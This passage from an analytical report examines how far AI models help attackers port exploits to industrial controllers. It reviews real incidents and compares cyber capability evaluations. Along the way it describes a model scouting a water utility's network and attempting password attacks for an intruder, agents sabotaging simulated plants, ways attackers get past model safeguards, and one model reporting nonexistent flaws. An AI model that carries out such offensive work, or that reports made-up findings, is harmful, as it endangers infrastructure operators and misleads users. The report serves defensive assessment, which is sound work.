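Forescout may also have faced fewer restrictions on the models than an ordinary customer. Anthropic's safeguards block work on exploits by default, but its Cyber Verification Program relaxes them for approved security teams. Forescout has been accepted, but it does not say in its account of the port whether the researchers used this access.

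The safeguards are not a reliable barrier. In its earlier study, Forescout found that criminals were still getting around the restrictions on commercial models. They can also download models and run them on their own computers. One of these, Kimi K2.5, was the only model besides Opus 4.6 to complete both of the study's exploit-building puzzles. It did much worse on a real program used in Wi-Fi access points and routers. In all five attempts, it reported serious flaws that did not exist, while Opus 4.6 found a real one in three of its five attempts. Kimi's success on the puzzles is therefore weak evidence that it could have ported the WAGO exploit.

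### Comparison with work done by hand

Forescout gives no figure for the time or cost of porting the exploit by hand, and there appears to be no published estimate elsewhere. Its concession that the researcher would have been faster and cheaper alone rests on judgement rather than measurement, but it is fairly credible because Forescout sells security products and so has a commercial reason to emphasise the threat from AI.

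The concession applies to researchers who needed less help than almost anyone else would, because Vedere Labs had discovered the flaw and written the original exploit. A competent attacker who knew office computers but not PLCs might have saved more time with AI, though the experiment didn't test this either.

The nearest comparison between AI and manual work comes from another Forescout project, which looked for flaws rather than porting exploits. *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left to patch* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the team used Claude models and existing security tools to examine ten pieces of networking software for connected devices, and confirmed 99 vulnerabilities, 66 of them previously unknown. The work took about 90 hours, compared with roughly nine months of manual code analysis in an earlier investigation. The models cost between $1,200 and $2,300,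 or about $12 to $23 per confirmed vulnerability.

This comparison favours AI. The team had studied seven of the ten pieces of software before, and it used records of earlier investigations to write 32 rules about what the system should look for. The 90 hours do not include the time spent building the system. The earlier investigation also covered a somewhat different set of software. Even so, the difference is large enough that AI probably saved a lot of time.

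AI may have helped more in that project because a search for flaws can cover a lot of code, and wrong results can be discarded afterwards. Checking the results took about 80 of the 90 hours and confirmed only 99 of the 312 candidate flaws. A port, however, has to work on one particular device, so a single unexplained failure can stop it.

### A much cheaper result on a refrigeration controller

In October 2026, Amir Zaltzman of the security company Claroty carried out a related test, described in *Firmware to Root in 30 Minutes* (Zaltzman, 2026). An AI agent reproduced three published vulnerabilities in a Danfoss refrigeration controller and used two of them to take full control of a test device. This took about 28 minutes and $6.

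The agent used Sonnet 4.6, which had managed only to crash the WAGO controller. It started with brief public descriptions of the flaws and no working exploit. Danfoss offered the controller's built-in software as a free, unencrypted download that required no registration. As in the WAGO experiment, the agent needed an expert's help. It reproduced two of the flaws but confidently followed a wrong approach to the third until the researcher redirected it and gave it a better analysis tool.

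The WAGO session cost almost 90 times as much as the Danfoss session, probably mainly because of the type of flaw. The WAGO flaw was a memory error, which is difficult to exploit on a device without source code or a debugger. The Danfoss flaws let an intruder bypass the login and give the device ordinary commands, which is usually much simpler. Having a working exploit for a related device apparently helped less than having an easy flaw to exploit.

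So neither price is typical of industrial equipment. An owner can't conclude from the WAGO result that porting an attack to another controller would cost hundreds of dollars, because even a different flaw in the same device might cost far more or far less to exploit.

### What one port can show about other devices

The experiment shows that a model available to the public in 2026 could help port a difficult exploit to a closed industrial device. Forescout reports a test on only one pair of controllers, so the result does not establish a success rate, and the same approach might have failed on another pair.

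The two controllers were also very similar, with the same maker, networking software and flaw, yet a single difference between them took up most of the session. Attacking an unrelated controller would be a different task from the one that cost $536, because the attacker might face another processor and operating system, and would probably have to find a new flaw and build an exploit for it.

However, some devices from different brands share software. Several manufacturers use Nucleus, and the software in the 90-hour study runs in industrial, medical and network equipment. Siemens has identified affected building controllers in three of its product lines. An exploit for one product may therefore help an attacker develop one for another maker's product, although the WAGO port shows that the remaining work can be hard even when both products have the same flaw.

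Forescout suggests that AI could eventually make it cheaper to adapt attacks to many related devices at once, but the experiment doesn't show how much cheaper. The second port might take less work than the first if the same difference between controllers came up again. But if each port still needed an expert and a physical device, running ten at once would take ten controllers and a researcher who could keep track of ten sets of false leads. An attacker who skipped the test devices and experimented on the victim's equipment would risk crashing it repeatedly and alerting the operators.

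Forescout expects this kind of attack to be less attractive than easier ones for now, because it is difficult and expensive. Attackers who recently disrupted American water utilities, for example, did not need such a sophisticated exploit.

### Stronger models since the experiment

The WAGO results may already understate what AI can do. When the report came out, Anthropic had stronger models than Opus 4.6, including Mythos Preview, which had been far better at building exploits for known Firefox flaws. Firefox is a popular program with public source code, so the improvement on a closed controller could be much smaller. By 23 September, about three weeks after the report, the press was covering Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5.

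A comparison with Forescout's earlier study also suggests rapid progress. In 2025, 93% of the 50 models Forescout tested failed to build exploits. A year later, four of eight models built a simple one without help. The comparison exaggerates the improvement somewhat, because the researchers chose the eight partly for their strong results elsewhere and let them run commands themselves, whereas the 2025 models could only give instructions to a person.

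A better model would probably follow fewer false leads, which would reduce the AI bill and the hours of expert correction. Porting an attack would still require the controller's software and usually a device to test on. Repeating the WAGO port with a newer model would show how much less money and expert time it now takes, especially if a novice supervised one attempt and an expert did another by hand.

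## AI-assisted attacks on industrial systems and the engineering knowledge they need

Forescout's port was a laboratory test with an expert in charge. In 2026, investigators described attackers using AI against working industrial sites. AI helped these attackers find equipment and write tools for it, but the reports describe no resulting physical damage. The attacks that did disrupt water supplies or wreck machinery depended more on exposed equipment and knowledge of how the machinery worked.

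### What an industrial attack requires

An attacker who wants to cause harm through a plant's computers has four needs.

| Need | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Finding a device | Locating a controller, or a computer connected to one, that the attacker can reach |
| Communicating with it | Sending messages in the device's protocol, the format it understands |
| Taking control of it | Getting the device to accept commands or new programs |
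| Process knowledge | Knowing which changes would harm the plant and which ones its operators or safety equipment would catch |

An intruder who can stop a pump at a waterworks may not know whether a tank will run dry by evening or a second pump will start automatically.

Some of these needs were easy to meet before AI. Search services list industrial devices that are open to the internet, and manufacturers supply software that communicates with their controllers. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* cites figures from Cato Networks, which recorded more than 235,000 automated requests to read data from industrial devices between September and November 2025. The requests went to 14,426 internet addresses in 70 countries. Finding and reading these devices was evidently easy, but all the attempts to change data came from a single machine.

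### The Monterrey water utility

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker broke into nine Mexican government bodies and stole large amounts of data. The security company Gambit recovered much of the attacker's material and asked Dragos, an industrial security company, to help examine the intrusion at the Monterrey area's water and drainage utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* is based on more than 350 files, mostly AI-written attack scripts. The attacker used Anthropic's Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's GPT models to process the stolen data.

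The attacker got into the utility's office network in January and told Claude to explore it. Claude found a server running an industrial gateway, software that passes data between a plant's control systems and its office computers. The attacker had given Claude no background on industrial systems, but Claude identified the gateway and rated it an important target. It then studied the manufacturer's documentation and tried to guess the password with an automated attack. The attack failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems.

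AI found a promising device but could not take control of it. The intrusion never reached the point where the attacker needed to communicate with a controller or know what would harm the water supply.

The model's recognition of the gateway matters more for protection by obscurity than the failed attack does. The attacker was looking for data to steal, showed no real knowledge of OT, and might easily have ignored an unfamiliar product name that the model noticed. Dragos says the model identified the gateway within hours of the network intrusion, and that this normally takes considerably longer by hand. That is a judgement rather than a measurement, and a curious intruder could also have looked the name up.

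Dragos concluded that current AI models give attackers no new industrial capabilities but make operational technology more visible to intruders already in the office network. Even the attacker's main program, 17,000 lines that Claude wrote and kept improving during the intrusion, was built from published techniques. Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks, so it has more commercial reason to exaggerate the threat than to play it down.

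More intruders may soon be in the Monterrey attacker's position. On 5 December, the FBI warned in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (FBI, 2026) that attackers had been using AI against organisations in several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The attackers automate many steps of an intrusion, from exploring a network to stealing data. Their software retries failed requests and uses newly found passwords faster than people can. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reported that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had also responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

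The FBI's warning describes activity involving websites, cloud services and login systems, not industrial controllers, and names neither attackers nor victims. A power company counts as critical infrastructure even if an intruder sees only its email, so the warning is not evidence of AI attacks on machinery. It does suggest that more attackers will get into the office networks of organisations that run machinery, where they could use an AI model to identify that machinery.

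### AI-written tools for Siemens controllers

On 19 August 2026, five US agencies jointly warned that attackers were using AI to write attack scripts from public information about Siemens programmable logic controllers (*Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*; NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026). The attackers disguised the scripts as ordinary monitoring software. They looked for controllers in the United States that were open to the internet and had outdated software or poor protection. Their main targets were in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings.

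The advisory says that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop working attack tools for industrial systems. This is strong official support for the idea that AI lowers the skill barrier, but the agencies give no figures. They do not compare the expertise and time needed with what was needed before AI, explain how they knew that AI had written the scripts, or say how often the scripts worked. One of the agencies is the National Security Agency, which may well have evidence it cannot publish.

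The advisory describes reconnaissance and preparation rather than sabotage. The agencies believe the attackers were testing their tools on particular controller models and studying the plants to cause disruption later. The attackers also changed some data on controllers, possibly as a test. Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, notes that the advisory does not attribute the activity to anyone.

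Siemens controllers are widely used and have a lot of public documentation, but few attackers had the skill to turn that information into working tools. The advisory is therefore evidence that AI makes up for a shortage of skill, but it doesn't show that attackers have begun to target niche platforms they used to ignore.

The AI could also draw on existing free software for communicating with Siemens controllers, which the attackers' scripts used. A controller from a small manufacturer may have no such software and few public manuals, so an AI model would have to work out much more on its own.

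Brian Proctor, who runs a company that tests industrial security, told Greig that AI had made it faster for people to turn a published vulnerability into a working script they could not have written themselves. "The barrier that used to be expertise is now time," he said. Forescout's port still needed an expert, but it involved a difficult memory flaw. The attackers in the advisory were looking for controllers with known flaws or default passwords. Zaltzman's $6 attack on a refrigeration controller probably better shows how much work such targets take, although it also needed an expert's help.

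### US water systems reached without an exploit

Attackers disrupted American water systems in 2026 by much simpler means. US agencies have traced a campaign against controllers at government, water and energy sites to at least March, and believe the attackers have links to Iran. According to Help Net Security, the attackers needed no exploit. They installed the manufacturer's configuration software on rented servers and used it to connect to controllers that were open to the internet.

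The attacks became much more widespread in July 2026, when CISA counted more than 100 targeted water systems (TechRadar, *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*). More than 30 were in Minnesota (McLaughlin, 2026, *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*). Some utilities told customers to boil their water and switched to manual operation (Lyngaas, 2026, *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*). The disruption seems to have been limited. Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, says that the attackers affected water pressure in some towns and that the boil-water notices were precautionary.

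Unit 42's *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026) examines a group that US agencies have tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The group had spent 18 months setting up more than 65 rented servers with commercial engineering software for several makes of controller, according to IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026). It needed no custom malware. In 2023 the group was known for putting political messages on controller screens, but in the recent attacks it changed the programs that run equipment and trigger alarms, and falsified the readings that operators saw.

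To move to another make of controller, these attackers mostly needed to get the manufacturer's software and learn to use it, because that software already handled communication with the device. AI might shorten the learning, but a controller that accepts connections from strangers has little protection beyond their lack of interest in attacking it. That interest can grow for reasons unrelated to AI. The July attacks took place during a war between the United States and Iran, which made small American waterworks worth attacking.

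AI may still have played some part. Sabin reports that the equipment in the August advisory had a key role in the water attacks, but this does not show that the same people were responsible for both or that AI helped anyone get into a waterworks. Experts told Sabin that AI is not fundamentally changing how attackers get in, but that it reduces the time and expertise needed to understand specialised equipment, which attackers might once have had to buy or study in technical manuals.

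The controllers were exposed partly because many water utilities are small and have little money for security, according to Kaspersky ICS CERT's *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity* (2026). CISA's advice was correspondingly basic and urged utilities to take controllers off the public internet as soon as possible, as Water Online's *CISA Urges Water And Wastewater Systems Sector To Protect OT* reports.

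### Sabotage that succeeded and sabotage that failed

Two cases from Israel show how much attackers' abilities vary. Both appear in *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026), in which ICS CERT, the industrial team at the security company Kaspersky, reviews published research.

In the first case, an intruder changed the settings of a food producer's refrigeration system, which destroyed its compressors. The intruder also locked the operators out of the central controller. Engineers could not get identical replacements for the compressors and had to rework much of the system, which took most of a week. The security company Profero, which handled the response, attributed the attack to Cyber Isnaad Front, a name it believes the Iranian state uses. Kaspersky was surprised by how well the attackers understood the design and weaknesses of industrial refrigeration.

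The review does not establish where the attackers got this knowledge. They may have had help from a refrigeration engineer, studied the subject for months or asked an AI model. The case shows that attackers with access to a system can use process knowledge to cause serious damage, but it does not show whether AI can supply that knowledge.

The second case is ZionSiphon, malware designed to sabotage Israeli water treatment and desalination plants. The security company Darktrace found that it could not work. Its check for whether it was running in Israel had a mistake, so the program deleted itself instead of attacking. The function meant to do the damage only added text to a settings file, and the code for communicating with industrial devices was unfinished. Kaspersky thought the developers were careless and immature.

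Help Net Security contrasts these cases to argue that knowledge of the machinery is "the whole distance between those outcomes". ZionSiphon is a poor example of this because an ordinary programming mistake stopped it, and an attacker who knew everything about desalination could have made the same one. Its developers failed at parts of the work that AI does relatively well. Even with correct code, the program might not have damaged a plant, but it failed too early to show whether its developers understood how a plant works.

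### Whether process knowledge is the remaining barrier

The table compares how attackers met each need in these cases.

| Case | Finding a device | Communicating | Taking control | Process knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monterrey | AI recognised a gateway | Not reached | AI tried and failed | Not reached |
| Siemens controllers | Internet search services | AI-written scripts and free software | AI-written scripts, known flaws and weak passwords | Attackers were still studying the plants |
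| US water systems | Controllers were open to the internet | Manufacturers' software | Controllers accepted the connection | Enough to disrupt some utilities |
| Israeli food plant | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded | Detailed, from an unknown source |
| ZionSiphon | Location check failed | Code unfinished | Code unfinished | Untested |

There is no evidence in any of these cases that an attacker learned from AI what would harm a process. That fits the claim that process knowledge is the remaining barrier. Help Net Security makes a strong version of this claim, arguing that few of the many people who want to destroy a plant have spent the years in industry needed to learn how.

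Apart from the food plant, the best evidence for this view is fast16, a sabotage program from 2005 that quietly falsified the results of engineering simulations. The research group SentinelLabs described it in 2026. Symantec found that it interfered only with certain simulations relevant to nuclear weapons, so its developers must have known a great deal of physics. They also added support for more versions of the simulation software, apparently as their targets changed. This specialised software had few users or experts, but that did not protect it from such an attacker, even two decades before AI could help.

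Physical damage may also be rare for reasons other than attackers' lack of engineering knowledge. Criminals usually want money, and states may hold back for fear of retaliation. Safety equipment and alert operators also stop some attacks. Nobody has measured how many attackers had access to a plant and wanted to destroy it, but gave up because they did not know how.

Disrupting a plant also takes much less knowledge than destroying its machinery. Attackers can lock operators out of a controller or falsify a display without knowing much about pumps. Kaspersky ICS CERT describes two incidents from 2026. In March, ransomware on the monitoring system of a water treatment plant in Minot, North Dakota, forced operators to work manually for about 16 hours, though the water remained safe. In April, a student in Taiwan halted four high-speed trains for 48 minutes by sending a false alarm over the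 railway's TETRA radio system, which had apparently kept the same settings for 19 years. An accomplice who knew some of the settings helped the student, who did not need to know how to damage a train because the railway was designed to stop when it received an alarm.

The need for process knowledge therefore protects plants mainly against attackers who want to cause lasting physical damage. It gives less protection against extortion or political protest, where a stoppage may be enough. Proctor told Greig that the second half of an attack takes little effort once reconnaissance is done. That may be true of causing a stoppage, but the food plant attack suggests that wrecking machinery is harder.

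### How much of that knowledge AI could supply

Kaspersky ICS CERT expects AI to soon make up for the knowledge that most attackers lack. It argues that industrial companies increasingly use AI models, including large public ones, for OT tasks, so the models accumulate knowledge that attackers will eventually exploit. This depends partly on whether AI developers train their models on what those companies send them, which Kaspersky does not show. But even without that data, models can learn how refrigeration or water treatment works in general from textbooks and manuals.

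According to Help Net Security, the knowledge gap began to close in the Monterrey case, because the model explained an industrial gateway to someone who had not known it was there. Such an explanation helps an attacker locate the controls, but not work out what would harm the process.

Attackers need knowledge of the specific site as well as general knowledge. Two waterworks can have the same controllers but different pipes, pumps and safeguards, and these details aren't in textbooks. The attackers in the August advisory were studying their targets, and those in the US water campaign copied the files that describe how controllers are programmed. This suggests that attackers still have to get much of their process knowledge from the plant itself, with or without AI.

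An AI model's advice about a plant is also harder to check than its code, because no compiler or test suite can catch the mistakes. An attacker rarely has a copy of the target plant, and a failed attempt on the real one may alert the operators. Simulated plants provide some of the missing feedback, and researchers have begun to test AI models in them.

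## Which targets capability evaluations cover

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network. Its coverage is the share of relevant programming languages, systems and devices that it tests. The public evaluations of 2026 mostly use browsers, Linux, web applications and corporate networks. A few use simulated industrial plants or real controllers. None of the 14 evaluations compared below lists a mainframe, a little-used programming language or a little-used operating system as a target.

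### Capture-the-flag tasks

A capture-the-flag task is a self-contained security puzzle. The model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to get a hidden string called the flag. These tasks are easy to score because the model either returns the right string or doesn't.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a suite of these tasks at several difficulty levels. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025, and that a year later Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

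AISI also rates tasks by how long they take a human expert. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, gives an earlier estimate that the length of tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview beat that trend. It solved all six of the longest tasks, which take experts eight to 12 hours, on every attempt, so the suite can barely measure stronger models. The tasks test skills such as reverse engineering and attacking websites, but neither post lists the systems involved.

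The research organisation RAND used capture-the-flag tasks to study how much AI helps people without expertise. In its first study, novices and more technical users had up to eight hours and access to the chatbots of August 2025. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and almost nobody solved the harder tasks. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues then gave the same tasks to Claude Code, an AI agent, running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026). It solved each task in under an hour, for less than $20 in total.

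The researchers gave instructions that contained no meaningful security knowledge and stepped in only when a process got stuck. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these tasks. This is an inference, because no novices took part in the second test, but it is reasonable for these tasks. It may not extend to unfamiliar equipment, since the same model, Opus 4.6, needed repeated correction from an expert to port the WAGO exploit. RAND's summary does not name the systems in its tasks.

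### Exploit-building benchmarks

In an exploit-building benchmark, the model has to turn a known flaw into a working exploit. ExploitBench, one of the best known, consists of 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, according to the security company MindFort. The flaws come from 13 releases of Chrome.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. A model's training data is less likely to include such recent flaws, which may explain part of the gap.

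*ExploitGym* (2026) covers much more software. It has 520 tasks based on 161 ordinary programs, 193 based on the Linux kernel (the core of that operating system), and a set based on V8. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% on it, according to noze. The V8 flaws came from the browser project's public issue tracker, and some of the kernel flaws came from a programme that publishes working exploits with detailed explanations. Few niche platforms have public records like these, so benchmarks built this way will tend to feature software that experts have already studied closely.

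Governments use these benchmarks too. In July 2026, AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with other models on ExploitBench, so the assessment relied at least partly on a test of one component of one browser.

### Cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated network where a model can safely attempt a whole attack. *RangeFactory* (2026) defines a multi-hop range as one where the attacker has to use each machine it takes over to reach the next part of the network. Ranges therefore test planning and recovery from mistakes as well as individual skills.

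AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

Other researchers have built more ranges. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) has eight enterprise-like ranges containing 156 machines, along with 110 flaws in 15 real web applications. *RangeFactory* automates the work and combines environments for 239 known flaws with 20 enterprise-style network layouts to produce 1,840 candidate ranges. These ranges vary far more in layout than in targets. A system can appear in them only if somebody has built a test environment for one of its flaws.

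Zero Energy is AISI's hardest range so far. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes it as the IT network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research and, despite the range's name, mentions no power plant or other industrial equipment. AISI deliberately left a weak route for models to find in earlier ranges, but Zero Energy has no such route and has stronger security controls.

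AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved the Zero Energy range in every run they completed. The models differed mainly in cost.

| Model | Runs solved | Median cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11, plus one that an unrelated fault cut short | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

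Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they had no login details. The results are therefore better evidence of what the models can do inside a network than of whether they can get into one. AISI plans to test these abilities separately.

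Other conditions may have made the range harder. The models had no internet access, and the network was smaller than most corporate ones, which left fewer ways in. AISI had spent five months building and securing the range, and expected it to remain challenging for some time. Both Astra models solved it by forming and testing hypotheses and building their own tools, an approach AISI had not seen in its ranges before. An attacker targeting a platform with few published techniques would need the same ability.

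AISI made this range harder by improving its defences. Sperisen and colleagues likewise want future tests to include defenders who can detect and counter an attack. These changes make sense for corporate networks, but many niche platforms have weak defences and are protected by attackers' unfamiliarity with them. Evaluations could get harder every year in this way without producing new evidence about such platforms.

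### Tests with industrial targets

AISI's other early range, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology (OT). Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April 2026, but AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at industrial attacks, because it had got stuck on the range's ordinary IT sections.

In May, AISI reported that a later version of the same model had solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. AISI describes both ranges as small, undefended networks in which the attacker already has initial access. AISI does not describe Cooling Tower's industrial equipment in the posts, so readers cannot tell whether it is common or obscure.

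An earlier result comes from a 48-hour capture-the-flag event that Dragos ran for human competitors in October 2025. It attracted more than 1,000 teams. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano et al., 2025) describes how an AI system called CAI performed in the event. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues built CAI, so they had an interest in a good result, but they also used the competition's official leaderboard.

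CAI solved 32 of the 34 challenges and finished sixth, although its team stopped it after 24 hours. The top three human teams each solved 33. CAI briefly held first place between the seventh and eighth hours. People fetched the challenges, submitted the answers and gave it minor guidance. It also lost points for using every official hint.

The challenges were about industrial systems, but many involved examining evidence such as Windows event logs, recorded network traffic and suspicious programs, which is closer to investigating an attack than to carrying one out. The result is good evidence that AI can interpret industrial material, but much weaker evidence that it can take over a controller.

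*CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026), a more recent benchmark, covers electrical substations. Its 81 tasks involve the digital equipment that controls and protects parts of a power grid. The model reads configuration files in 30 tasks and analyses recorded network traffic in another 30. In the remaining 21, it interacts with a simulated device that runs real industrial communication software.

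GPT-5.1, the best of the five models, solved 86.4% of the tasks. The live tasks were harder. With ordinary tools, GPT-5.1 succeeded on 60.1% of them and MiniMax M2.5 on 31.2%. With tools made for substation protocols, GPT-5.1 succeeded on 98.1% and MiniMax M2.5 on 82.6%. Ready-made tools had also helped weaker models in the Brainfuck experiments.

*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether an AI agent could harm an industrial plant. It connected real controllers from Siemens, Schneider, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi to simulations of four physical processes, such as heating or keeping a tank at the right level. The agent received the controller's network address, a description of the process and a harmful goal. It had to work out for itself how to communicate with the controller and which stored values mattered. An attempt counted as a success only if an independent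 record of the simulated process showed the harmful condition lasting 30 seconds.

Five models made 240 attempts, each limited to 100 actions and one hour, and 75 (31.3%) succeeded. GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 attempts, and the other four models succeeded in 5 to 15 each. Success rates varied widely between controllers.

| Furthest point reached | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Did not read valid data from the controller | 98 |
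| Read data but did not change anything relevant to the process | 5 |
| Changed a relevant value but did not sustain the harm | 62 |
| Sustained the harm | 75 |

These results are some of the first direct evidence on whether AI can supply process knowledge, which none of the recorded attacks showed it doing. GPT 5.5 changed a relevant value in 40 attempts and then caused the harm in 38 of them. So for a simple process, a strong model could work out most of what it needed from a short description and live feedback. The feedback mattered; in a separate comparison, success after a relevant change rose from 44.2% to 64.0% with more detailed information about the process.

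A real plant would be harder to attack. The simulations were simplified, and some included automatic protections, but none had operators who could notice the attack. The agents also started with access to the controller, which the Monterrey attacker never obtained.

Two more projects have industrial equipment or simulations but have published less about how well AI can attack them. The U.S. Department of Energy announced Stormbreaker, a testbed for AI in power systems and OT, in July 2026 (*CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation*, 2026). Researchers can change one part of a test at a time, such as the tools or the environment, or make a scenario harder until the model fails. The announcement doesn't include results or the number of tasks. *BlueSTAR* (2026) tests AI systems that defend networks. One of its two ranges has a power distribution process, and the other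 has a water tank run by a Siemens controller.

### Private tests

Some evaluators keep their tests secret so that models cannot learn the answers in training. The security company Irregular does this with a benchmark that measures whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage attack. *CyScenarioBench* explains that the company's staff study real incidents and build new scenarios from them. The simulated organisations have websites, internal networks and employees whom the model can try to deceive.

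CyScenarioBench is designed partly to test whether AI lets people with little skill carry out attacks they could not have managed before, which is also the main question for protection by obscurity. Its description lists legacy systems among the things a model may encounter, but does not specify which ones, how often they appear, or how many scenarios there are. Keeping the scenarios secret makes the scores a more trustworthy measure of reasoning, but prevents outsiders from checking which systems the benchmark covers.

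Irregular also tests new models for their developers. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% in both network attack simulation and vulnerability research, compared with 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Their scores for avoiding detection were almost the same, at 52% for Astra and 51% for Sol. Irregular found that Astra could consistently exploit serious flaws across a range of targets, but not fully hardened ones. How far this applies to unusual equipment depends on which targets Irregular tested.

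### What the evaluations leave out

The table lists the targets of 14 evaluations. "Not stated" means that the post, summary or paper discussed above does not give the information.

| Evaluation | Languages, systems and devices | Number of tasks | OT included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's task suite | Not stated, apart from websites and programs to reverse engineer | Not stated | Not stated |
| RAND's tasks | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
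| ExploitBench | V8, in 13 Chrome releases | 20 | No |
| ExploitGym | 161 ordinary programs, the Linux kernel and V8 | 713, plus those for V8 | No industrial category |
| The Last Ones | Corporate network | 1 range with 32 steps | None mentioned |
| Zero Energy | Corporate network | 1 range | None mentioned |
| AgentCyberRange | 15 web applications and enterprise-like networks | 110 flaws and 8 ranges | None mentioned |
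| RangeFactory | Enterprise-style networks | 1,840 candidate ranges | None mentioned |
| CyScenarioBench | Corporate networks, with some legacy systems | Not stated | Not stated |
| Cooling Tower | IT network and industrial systems | 1 range | Yes |
| Dragos competition | Windows logs, industrial network traffic and program files | 34 | Yes |
| CritBench | Substation files, network traffic and a simulated device | 81 | Yes |
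| PLCBench | Four commercial PLCs with simulated processes | 16 pairings of controller and process | Yes |
| Stormbreaker | Power systems and other OT | Not stated | Yes |

Evaluations still mostly use mainstream targets, though less so than a year or two earlier. Five of the 14 evaluations in the table include operational technology (OT). That proportion overstates OT coverage across the field, because the table includes specialised industrial tests but leaves out many ordinary ones. Keppler and colleagues reviewed a larger set of earlier benchmarks and found that they overwhelmingly covered standard IT.

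Task counts show a similar pattern. CritBench, PLCBench and the Dragos competition have 131 tasks in total, compared with at least 843 in ExploitBench, ExploitGym and AgentCyberRange's set of flaws. OT therefore accounts for about 13% of the tasks in these six evaluations. This measure is crude because reading one configuration file and compromising a browser each count as one task.

Most kinds of niche platform are missing altogether.

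| Niche target | Evaluations that name one | Closest evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Mainframes | 0 of 14 | Tests of COBOL translation |
| Long-tail languages | 0 of 14 | Tests of programming in Idris, Brainfuck and Structured Text |
| Minority operating systems | 0 of 14 | Anthropic's searches for flaws in OpenBSD and FreeBSD |
| Older controllers | 1 of 14 (PLCBench) | Forescout's port between two WAGO controllers |

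The language tests measure whether a model can write or translate a program and don't cover attacks. Anthropic's work on OpenBSD and FreeBSD involved attacks, but it searched for new flaws and isn't a test that others can repeat on each new model. PLCBench's older controller is a Siemens S7-300, from a product line that dates from the 1990s. Even there, the agents were allowed to change stored values but not the controller's program, so PLCBench did not test whether they could write code in a PLC language.

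A zero in the table means that no evaluation lists such a target, though the undisclosed tests may contain some. AI developers also run tests that the table does not cover, and the examples they publicise tend to involve mainstream software. Anthropic used Firefox to measure exploit building. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that the previously unknown flaws GPT-6 Astra found were in browsers and operating systems.

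Practical reasons probably explain much of the imbalance. A researcher can run hundreds of copies of a Linux program at once and delete them afterwards. With physical controllers, Zhou and colleagues had to run the attempts on each device one at a time and restore its settings after each attempt. The 240 attempts took 118 controller-hours. A mainframe or a discontinued device could also be hard to get. Browsers and operating systems deserve attention anyway, because a flaw in one can affect millions of people.

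The choice of targets also reflects what developers consider most dangerous. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches Critical, the highest level of cyber risk, if it can either build exploits for previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. OpenAI judged that both Astra models had reached this level, and Zero Energy was a suitable test of it. But a model that could break into thousands of poorly defended, unfamiliar devices and no hardened ones would not meet the definition.

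## Whether results on common targets hold for obscure ones

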